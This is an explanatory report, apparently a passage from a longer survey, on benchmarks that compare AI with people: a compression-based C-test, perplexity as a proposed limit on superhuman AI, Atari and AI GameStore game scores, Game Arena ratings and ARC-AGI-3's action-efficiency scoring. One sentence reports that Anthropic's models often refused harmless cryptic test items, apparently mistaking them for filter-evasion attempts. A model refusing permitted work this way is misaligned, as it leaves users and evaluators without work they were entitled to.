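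Twelve language models took the test, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had three attempts at every item and had to give the next five terms without a mistake. Success rates fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate falls to 50%, which was 143 bits for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ability had a correlation of 0.87 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, across the ten models that have both scores.

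In theory, each extra bit of difficulty doubles the effort of a blind search for the answer, so the scale should keep its meaning however capable machines become. The measured difficulties are upper bounds, though, because an untried hint may need fewer bits. Much cruder measures predicted success nearly as well. The number of characters in the original rule had a correlation of −0.68 with success, although it was a poor predictor on the batteries supplied by the other two reference models.

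Hernández-Orallo describes the hardest part of the scale as a window for measuring "supra-intelligence". For GPT-5.6 Sol, it runs from 190 bits, where the fitted success rate drops below a third, to 380 bits, the difficulty of the hardest item. The window contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Anthropic's models often refused to answer, perhaps because they mistook cryptic sequences for attempts to get round their safety filters. On eight of the ten items, at least one of these models refused at least once. Their reported results therefore come from versions that hand refused requests to a different model, which produced roughly two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1.

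No people took the test. The hardest items are beyond most attempts by current models, but whether they are beyond people is unknown.

Hernández-Orallo also checked for bias when a reference machine is tested on items it certified. Some bias is inevitable, because an item is included only if the machine could solve it with a hint. To look for further bias, Hernández-Orallo tested Qwen3-14B and another small model, Phi-4-reasoning, on the 28 items that both had certified. Each machine's own difficulty ratings predicted its successes and failures better than the other machine's ratings did, by 0.18 in correlation for Qwen and 0.07 for Phi. For the 12 regular examinees, the two sets of ratings predicted results about equally well. The size of the bias is uncertain because there were only 28 items, most of them easy, but Hernández-Orallo left the reference machines out of the ranking because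 of it.

The choice of reference machine made little difference to the other examinees' rankings. Three reference models ranked the 12 examinees almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. This answers the old objection better than the translation argument does, but more narrowly, because all three are language models and two belong to the same family. They have probably learned much the same things from much the same text. What counts as simple in the test still depends on what people have written, even though the test has no human baseline, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and lean towards Western culture.

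### Perplexity as a limit on superhuman AI

The C-test uses a language model's predictions to set the penalty for a hint. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using the quality of such predictions to track and limit AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for tracking progress at prediction because most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text.

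Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next in a document. Encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, and lower is better.

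KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal source code, and that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1.

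Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on such limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Perplexity is attractive partly because a model cannot improve its score just by learning the format of a particular exam. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for that reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

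Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. However, a limit based on loss would leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. In figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4.5 even has a better (lower) loss than o3 but a worse score on the index, 137 against 149.

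Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit could shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the evaluation, or could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. And because each company measures loss on its own private code, a loss of 0.9 at one company doesn't mean the same as 0.9 at another. The choice of text affects perplexity much as the choice of reference machine affects universal intelligence. Kaplan wants to combine several measures and have outside evaluators work inside the laboratories.

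Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the pattern would hold there, especially once a cap pushed developers to look for gains elsewhere.

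Perplexity also has no value that naturally corresponds to human ability. A loss of 0.76 indicates ability only because people know what models with that loss could do, and later training can change what those models can do without changing the loss. A limit on how far AI may exceed people would therefore need another test to compare AI with people.

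## Video games: one Atari tester and the AI GameStore's 106 players

Video games allow a direct comparison between people and programs, which perplexity lacks, because both can play under the same rules and be scored the same way. Researchers began with the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and for years compared their programs' scores with those of a single person.

### One tester and 57 Atari games

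In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. A point in one game is worth nothing in another, so they put every result on a common scale. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

normalised score = 100 × (machine's score − random play) / (human score − random play).

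Random play scores 0% and the human baseline scores 100%. The baseline is a professional games tester's average score over around 20 attempts at each game, each lasting at most five minutes. The tester practised each game for about two hours beforehand.

Five years later a program outscored the tester on all 57 games in what had become the standard set. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) used the same learning method and settings for every game, although the program learned each one from scratch. Skiing took longest, because each missed gate adds five seconds to a time that the program receives only at the bottom of the hill. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to outscore the tester at Skiing, about 41 years of non-stop play at 60 frames a second, and its final score was 101%. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that needed about a two-hundredth of the experience,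 still more than two months of play.

The tester was not especially good. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, called the tester's scores a beginner's baseline and put the world record for each game in their place. The choice decides the verdict on Agent57 in Montezuma's Revenge, a maze full of traps. Random play earns nothing there, so the formula reduces to a division:

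| Human baseline | Baseline score | Agent57's 9,352 points, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 4,753 | 197% |
| World record | 1,219,200 | 0.8% |

The results are less extreme in other games. Across the 54 games for which Toromanoff and colleagues list a record, Agent57's published scores have a median of about 39% and beat the record in 15. The better of the two programs they tested in 2019 had a median of 3.1%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) makes the same criticism and argues that programs should have to beat the records before anyone calls them superhuman.

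Part of the gap comes from different time limits. Record holders played for hours, while Agent57 had to stop after 30 minutes and the tester after five. In Atlantis a good program never dies, so six times as much time brings roughly six times the score. A record is also the best of countless attempts by enthusiasts, so it shows roughly what people can achieve at a game. The tester's average reflects one person's play after two hours of practice, and neither figure shows how well an ordinary adult would do.

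### Games that people make for people

The AI GameStore, which appeared in February 2026, replaces the single tester with a group of ordinary players and the old console with current games. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) define a human game as one that people design for people to play. They propose to measure general intelligence by how well a machine learns to play any such game, compared with a typical person on the same budget. They call the space of all such games, including those not yet invented, the "Multiverse of Human Games", and they give more weight to games that people are more likely to create and pass on. Universal task distributions like the one behind the anytime test instead put most of their weight on tasks that nobody would build or enjoy. Hernández-Orallo, who co-designed that test, also co-authored *AI GAMESTORE*.

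Ying and colleagues reason that people and other animals use play to prepare for the demands of life. A game simplifies some real activity, such as planning a campaign or guessing a rival's intentions. Games that last for centuries, such as chess and Go, presumably exercise abilities people value. Anyone who could quickly learn every game people might invent would therefore have most of the abilities human life requires.

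The games' coverage is doubtful because people keep games they enjoy, and many demanding activities, such as checking a contract for errors, make poor games. Success at a single game is also weak evidence of general ability. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and can do nothing else. Ying and colleagues avoid that objection by having one player handle the whole range of games, so their result depends on how well the chosen games represent that range.

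### Rebuilding a hundred games

Testing models on the original games was impractical. The games are copyrighted and run on different systems, and many move too fast for a model that needs several seconds to reply. The team instead rebuilt popular games as small browser games.

They started from Apple's App Store, taking the top 100 games in five categories (action, adventure, casual, puzzle and board) in each of 15 countries. That makes 7,500 chart places, presumably with many repeats. They added 500 independent games from Steam, a store for computer games, and kept only titles with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the remaining games on four points:

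- A session should take only a few minutes.
- JavaScript should be able to reproduce the game.
- The game should have a numerical score.
- Players should not need much knowledge specific to the game, as they do in poker.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from descriptions to write new versions of the hundred games that remained after selection. Every version had to work with the keyboard alone, pause on command, keep score and get harder from level to level. A language model also wrote scripts that tried out different actions, and it repaired the code until the game passed. Then one of the researchers played the game and typed in complaints and suggestions, which the model used to revise it. Each game took 4.7 rounds of this feedback on average, and about half an hour from start to finish.

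To check how closely the rebuilt games resemble the originals, 25 people played the team's ten public games. After each one, they watched a clip of the original and a clip of an unrelated game. They rated the similarity of the rules and mechanics at 86 out of 100 for the original and 17 for the unrelated game. An unrelated game is easy to tell apart, but the high rating for the originals suggests that the rebuilt games kept the main ideas, though they may have lost some of the appeal. In the main study, players rated the hundred games at 52 out of 100 for fun, which is modest for versions of games that users rate above 4.5 out of 5. However, the study's players are a different audience from those users, because they were paid to play assigned games for two minutes each.

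Badia and colleagues note that outside companies made the Atari games, so researchers could not shape them, even unintentionally, to favour a particular result. The GameStore partly lacks this advantage, because a language model wrote the code for its games and its co-authors made all the corrections.

### About ten people per game

For the human baseline, Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, with a mean age of 39, through the website Prolific. Each person played ten randomly assigned games for 120 seconds each. They could retry a game within that time but could not return to it later. The baseline therefore describes people who were new to these versions of the games, though some had surely played Angry Birds or Water Sort before.

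The 106 people made 1,060 attempts in total, which is only ten or eleven per game. The human baseline for a game is the median of those few scores, so it is imprecise. The ten players of the invented game in the opening section had a median of 40. With about 98% confidence, the median of the population they come from lies between 20 and 90, their second-lowest and second-highest scores. A machine's normalised score in that game could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Such errors matter a great deal for any claim about one game, but they largely cancel over a hundred games and so have little effect on the overall score.

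### How the scoring rule treats failure

A program can have a high average over many games while failing at some of them, as Atari researchers had found. Badia and colleagues compared six programs, and MuZero had the highest mean score, at 5,662% of the tester's level. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but learned nothing in Venture. When the researchers capped each game's score at 100% before averaging, MuZero fell from first place to last.

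The GameStore's rule for a single game is

normalised score = 100 × (machine's score / human median), but at least 1 and at most 10,000.

The overall score is the geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the product of all hundred scores. A tenfold lead in one game offsets a tenfold deficit in another, so one very high score cannot dominate the average the way Beam Rider's did.

The geometric mean also punishes failure severely. Suppose a machine gets nothing in 35 games, each of which therefore counts as 1, and reaches 30% of the human median in the other 65. Its overall score is

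1^0.35 × 30^0.65 ≈ 9.

The arithmetic mean of the same results is about 20, and the median is 30. Raising the scores in the 35 failed games from 1 to 10 would more than double the geometric mean, to about 20. Doubling the scores in the other 65 games would raise the geometric mean only to 14.

The choice of 1 as the floor also affects the score. With a floor of 0.1 the same machine would score about 4, and with no floor a single zero would reduce the whole result to zero. The rule would lower people's scores too. Someone who matched the median in nine games and scored nothing in the tenth would get 63, where an arithmetic mean would give 90. A score of 100 therefore represents a hypothetical player who matches the median in every game, and many real people might score lower.

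Unlike the Atari formula, the rule does not subtract the score from random play, so a machine gets credit for points it could have earned by pressing keys at random.

### What seven models scored

Ying and colleagues tested seven models that can read images as well as text, and ran each of them three times on every game.

| Model | Score (human median = 100) | 95% interval | Median tokens per game |
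|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 | 5.9–11.3 | 108,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 | 5.5–10.7 | 160,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.4–10.3 | 285,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 | 5.1–9.7 | 382,000 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 4.4–8.4 | 202,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 | 4.3–7.8 | 146,000 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 4.7 | 3.4–6.4 | 129,000 |

The best score appears as 8.5% elsewhere in the paper. The differences among the top six models are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 gained no visible advantage from having the same developer as the model that wrote the games.

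The models scored close to their overall average on few individual games. They scored below 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games and 10% to 30% of it on most of the rest. They beat the median person on a handful of easy games, where carrying out a simple strategy quickly is enough. As the invented machine in the example above illustrates with a similar spread of scores, an overall score below 10% does not mean that a model scores below 10% on most games.

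The ranking agrees well with conventional benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.94 with a widely used composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ying and colleagues call this preliminary, since it involves only seven models, and the order of the top six could easily change on a rerun. They also compared the scores for separate abilities with specialised tests and found correlations between 0.66 and 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that is better overall tends to do better on both tests even if they measure different abilities.

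### Thinking while the game is paused

People and models both get two minutes of game time, but models get extra time to think because the harness pauses the game after every second of play. During each pause, the harness sends the model instructions, recent screenshots, and the model's latest actions and notes. The model replies with updated notes and key presses for the next second, which is divided into five equal steps, and then the game resumes. This happens 120 times per game.

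People finished each game in two minutes. The models took 12 to 18 times as long by one of the paper's figures, and 15 to 20 times by another. Many spent at least 20 minutes on a game, or about ten seconds per decision. If the games did not pause for the models, a model at that speed would make only 12 decisions per game, and it would probably do much worse in the 45 games that depend on quick reactions. The reported scores therefore favor the models in this respect.

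The harness also holds the models back, because they must commit to a full second of actions before seeing what happens, while a person can correct a jump halfway through. To find out how much this matters, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little coordination or timing, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy. The models scored between 5.9 and 8.2 on these games, almost the same as on the full set, so slow reactions can explain only part of the gap.

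### Memory, planning and unstated rules

Three of the co-authors rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of seven abilities: visual processing, coordination in space and time, memory, planning, physical reasoning, social reasoning, and world-model learning, which means working out rules that the instructions omit. The raters agreed well overall, with a reliability coefficient of 0.81, but the coefficient was only 0.56 for the ability they rated least consistently.

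The models did worst on games that require memory, planning or world-model learning. They came close to human performance only on games that rely heavily on one ability, and their scores fell steeply as games required more abilities at once. In the version of Water Sort, where players pour coloured liquids between tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In the version of Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, and sometimes away from the target.

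These findings rest on few games. Four games mainly test planning, and the models averaged 3.6% of the human median on them. Three mainly test world-model learning, and the models averaged 4.2% on those. They averaged 15.5% on the 17 games that mainly test visual processing. No game mainly tests memory, and the average demand for it across the set is 0.2 out of 5.

The models' low scores on memory may also be partly due to the harness, which lets a model keep only its own notes and some recent screenshots. Preserving GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning between turns greatly raised its score on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody seems to have tried the same change on the GameStore's games. If it helped as much there, the low memory scores would be due more to the test's design than to the models.

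### Newer models

In the most recent GameStore result, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 on the ten public games while running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. That is about twice the 5.9 that Opus 4.5 scored on the same games with the standard harness, and the new run used about 60% more tokens. Both the model and the harness changed, so the gain could come from either. It could also be luck, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on those games runs from 2.1 to 16.9.

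There appear to be no published scores for GPT-6 or its contemporaries. OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply over the summer, so the results from early 2026 are probably a poor guide to how well such models would do.

The game company Arkadium has published scores on its own games for some models released between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6. In Block Champ, a block puzzle, GPT-5.5 averaged 899 points, or 64% of the human average of 1,397. GPT-5.5's average was about 0.1% of the best human score, 705,299. The choice between an average and a record matters as much here as in Montezuma's Revenge. Arkadium reported these figures itself, for one game, and they do not show how GPT-5.5 would do on the GameStore.

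### How far a hundred casual games reach

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their hundred games cover only a small part of the Multiverse of Human Games. All are screen-and-keyboard games played for at most two minutes, so they can't test whether a player remembers a clue from three hours ago or sticks to a plan for a week. The Multiverse also includes football, charades and hide-and-seek, which have spread much further than most apps. Testing a machine on those would require a body or other people to play with.

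The charts cover countries as different as Brazil, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but they record what smartphone owners were downloading at one moment, which also depends on advertising. The five categories leave out role-playing, sports and strategy games. The filters then removed games that were long, hard to program or hard to score, though these may still be important to people.

To check coverage, the team compared descriptions of its hundred games with those of about 345,000 titles in two large catalogues. The most similar titles came from 29 of the 31 largest genre families. This is weak evidence of broad coverage, because one similar description is enough to count a whole family as covered. The team also found that few of its games resembled narrative games, simulations, real-time strategy games or quizzes.

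The filter against specialised knowledge is reasonable, because a poker expert's score would reflect years of practice and a model's would reflect the poker books in its training data. But a game that needs no specialised knowledge can still draw on everyday knowledge. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that Atari players know at once that a ladder is for climbing and a skull is best avoided. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points, while collecting it keeps the aircraft flying. People guess from the word "fuel" that they should collect the containers, but the programs shot them and soon ran out of fuel. This everyday knowledge explains part of the difference between people and machines in a new game, and the GameStore does not measure it separately from the ability to learn.

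The games also test some abilities more than others. Of the 70 games with one dominant demand, 56 mainly test coordination or visual processing. The models did relatively well on those, so a more even selection would probably have lowered their scores.

The GameStore's main advantage over the Atari set is that it can grow. Ninety of the hundred games are secret, and Ying and colleagues estimate that a small team could add thousands more within months. People can also invent variants, as two students did in a trial with new rules for 30 of the games. In one, a cat can chase a mouse anywhere on the screen but must see it first. However, a developer could use the same method to generate thousands of casual games and train a model on them, much as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects developers did with grid puzzles. A high score would then show mastery of two-minute casual games but leave open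 how well the model could play the full range of human games.

### Models against models

Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle launched in August 2025, uses games without any human baseline. Models play each other and receive a rating of the kind chess players have, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. In the standard version, a player rated R₁ should score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

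per game against an opponent rated R₂, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise.

Eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, took part in the first chess contest. They received the position as text and had no chess software, and nothing checked whether their moves were legal. o3 won a three-day exhibition tournament, but the ranking came from a much larger set of games played out of public view. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between each pair of models, but the organisers later said more than 40, according to Chessdom. Forty games measure a win rate only to within about 15 percentage points, though each model's rating also depends on its games against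 the other six.

The arena has since added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players find the liars among them by talking. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf leaderboard in January 2026. Werewolf tests social reasoning, which is the main demand in only one of the GameStore's hundred games.

A contest between models is hard to saturate because the opponents improve along with the examinee. But, as in the machine-only Turing test, the results depend on which models take part and do not show where people would rank. The rating formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change its predictions. Organisers can at least track progress by keeping old models in the pool.

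Ratings can include people if they play in the same pool as the models. Arkadium's table for the card game gin rummy rates its human baseline at 1843, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 1702 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 1481. If those ratings follow the standard formula, the humans should win about 69% of games against GPT-5.5 and about 89% against Opus 4.7.

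## ARC-AGI-3: how many actions a newcomer needs

A game score shows how well a player does but not how much practice it took. Agent57 needed the equivalent of 41 years of play at the game Skiing to match a tester who had practised for about two hours. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to measure that difference. It gives players small games they have never seen and scores them on how many actions they need to finish, compared with people who were also new to the games.

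### Intelligence as efficient learning

The idea comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. ARC Prize summarises Chollet's alternative definition as skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks. Much simplified, the credit a system earns for mastering a task is

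difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

The difficulty is high when the task differs greatly from anything the system has practised. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, one after 50 moves and the other after five million. The first earns far more credit. A system earns less credit if its developer built in the rules beforehand, because it starts with more knowledge and has less to learn.

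Chollet expressed these quantities in bits of information, and nobody can calculate them for a person or a large language model. ARC-AGI-3 is a rough substitute for that calculation. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, its designers relied on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic ideas people have from very early in life. Examples are that objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and players don't need to know that green means "go".

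The designers measure experience by counting actions. *ARC-AGI-3* lists time, computation and risk as other resources they might have counted, and calls the choice of a single measure "opinionated". Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a machine can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score. The count therefore measures how much of a game a player has to experience before mastering it, which is only part of what efficiency usually means.

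### A game without instructions

The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A game can give the player up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Before they start, players know only which controls are available and that their goal is to win.

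The public game s5i5 has eight levels, and the player has to discover which cells on the screen are controls. On the last level, clicking one cell shortens a part of one colour, clicking another lengthens a part of a different colour, and a third control rotates something. The player must also work out which arrangement completes the level, then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize published notes by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that include a plan to extend one part to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first part to length 1. Of the 11 people who tried s5i5, four finished it, one got stuck on the last level, and six completed four levels or fewer.

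Every game opens with an easy level that teaches the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Random key presses solve the opening level of one public game, ls20, about once in 355 tries. For levels in general, the designers allowed random play to succeed at most once in 10,000 tries. They also checked that the games differ, counting two as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as their separate solutions combined.

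### From actions to a score

ARC Prize calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If the baseline is 40 actions and the agent takes 80, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give a level score of 25%. The designers square the ratio because they considered 50% too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a maximum level score of 132%, but the paper's text and the current documentation both give the maximum as 115%.

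Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. Here is an invented game with six levels:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 115% (capped) |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% |
| 6 | 60 | stopped at 300 | 0% |

The weights add up to 21, so the game score is

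(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 115% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 25%) / 21 ≈ 41%.

The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 15/21 or about 71%, however efficient the agent was. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

The agent in the table stopped at 300 actions because the foundation ends an attempt once an agent has used five times the human baseline on a level. Without a limit, testing would cost even more than the tens of thousands of dollars it already does. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level that takes five times the baseline earns only 4%. The agent does lose little on that level, but players must complete the levels in order, so it apparently also loses the points for every later level. If this agent had needed six times the baseline to understand level 2 but could have matched people on the rest,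 it would have lost the points for levels 3 to 6, which make up 86% of the game's weight. The people who set the baselines had a time limit rather than a limit on actions.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt per game. Staff asked them to wrap up each attempt after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Nobody told them that the study was related to AI.

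The participants varied in age, education, income and occupation, but the foundation did not match them to any particular population. All of them could get to the testing centre on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday and were willing to play puzzle games for money.

The foundation's main claim is that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. The designers revised or dropped games that fell short, testing 414 candidate games to reach the final 135. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% describes people as a group and follows from how the designers selected the tasks.

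Individuals did much worse. The foundation's table of the 25 public games lists 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) were solves. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Many of those who failed came close. In bp35, for example, four people completed eight of the nine levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

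Some people probably failed because they gave up. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for successful ones, so most ended long before the time limit. Most of the pay was guaranteed, so another $5 gave people little reason to keep trying. The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but it could not exclude everyone who lost interest.

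The success rate may also differ for the other 110 games. The technical paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, for both people and machines, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

### The players the baseline leaves out

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the foundation takes the higher of the two middle values. Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions. The baseline is 60, and the six who failed don't affect it.

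If two of those six had persisted and finished in 200 actions each, the baseline would have risen to 90, and an agent that took 90 actions would score 100% instead of 44%. The baseline therefore depends partly on how patient the slower players were.

In 15 of the 25 public games, more than half of the players failed to finish, so the last levels of those games have no median action count across all players. ARC-AGI-3 compares a machine with the median *successful* newcomer, a higher standard than the median newcomer, so an agent that scores 60% may well have done better than most of the people who took the test.

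### The April 2026 rule changes

At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best player took. In April 2026, after people and programs had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games, ARC Prize replaced this with the median. It explains that on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. Someone who chose wrong and then played perfectly could still score badly against the second-best player.

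The change matters most on easy levels. If ten people complete a level, the baseline moves from second place to sixth, but if only two or three do, the median is already second place and the baseline stays the same. This happened on the last levels of five of the 25 public games, which only two or three people finished.

The foundation also raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%, which lets high scores on some levels make up for a low score on another. Under the old cap, a player who missed the baseline on one level would finish below 100% no matter how well they did on the rest. Now an agent can score 100% without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize still describes the score as if it required that. In a six-level game, an agent with 115% on each of the first five levels could take 50 actions on the last one, against a baseline of 40, and still score 100% overall.

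ARC Prize puts the combined effect of the two changes at about half a percentage point for both people and machines. That is surprisingly small for people, because the median is a much easier standard than second place when many people finish. For machines, half a point is as much as the best model scored at launch.

### From below 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The models had no tools and all received the same short prompt. Each reply carried over to the next turn so that the model could leave itself notes. The foundation now calls this setup the standard harness. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next versions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%.

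The foundation chose a minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. In one test, a specialised harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that models could read the grids well enough, and that strategies designed for particular games did not carry over to new ones.

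OpenAI's engineers found a more general problem with the standard harness, under which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from that record. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

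OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the private reasoning and one that summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The public score rose to 38.3%, still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep the comparison fair.

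In September the foundation began to report scores for both the standard harness and the alternative, which it calls the provider adapter. The adapter lets a model use its developer's own features for managing memory, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. For the later models in the table below, the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the adapter scores come from the foundation's own results. ARC Prize does not name the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%, but it is presumably the adapter, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard harness.

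| Model and month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model leads. GPT-6.2 leads Fable 5.2 by about two points with the adapter but trails it by 11 with the standard harness. The standard harness still separates the leading models, while the adapter scores are all close to the maximum.

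Much of the confusion about these results came from comparing scores across the two columns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both from the standard harness. That is still a very large gain in two months, and it shows that better harnesses explain only part of the year's progress.

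With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run. The foundation paid people about $13 per game before bonuses.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because the foundation runs each configuration only once. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, the reverse of what one would expect. The foundation's testing policy also limits a run to $10,000, yet all 12 published Astra runs cost more.

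### Harnesses built for the games

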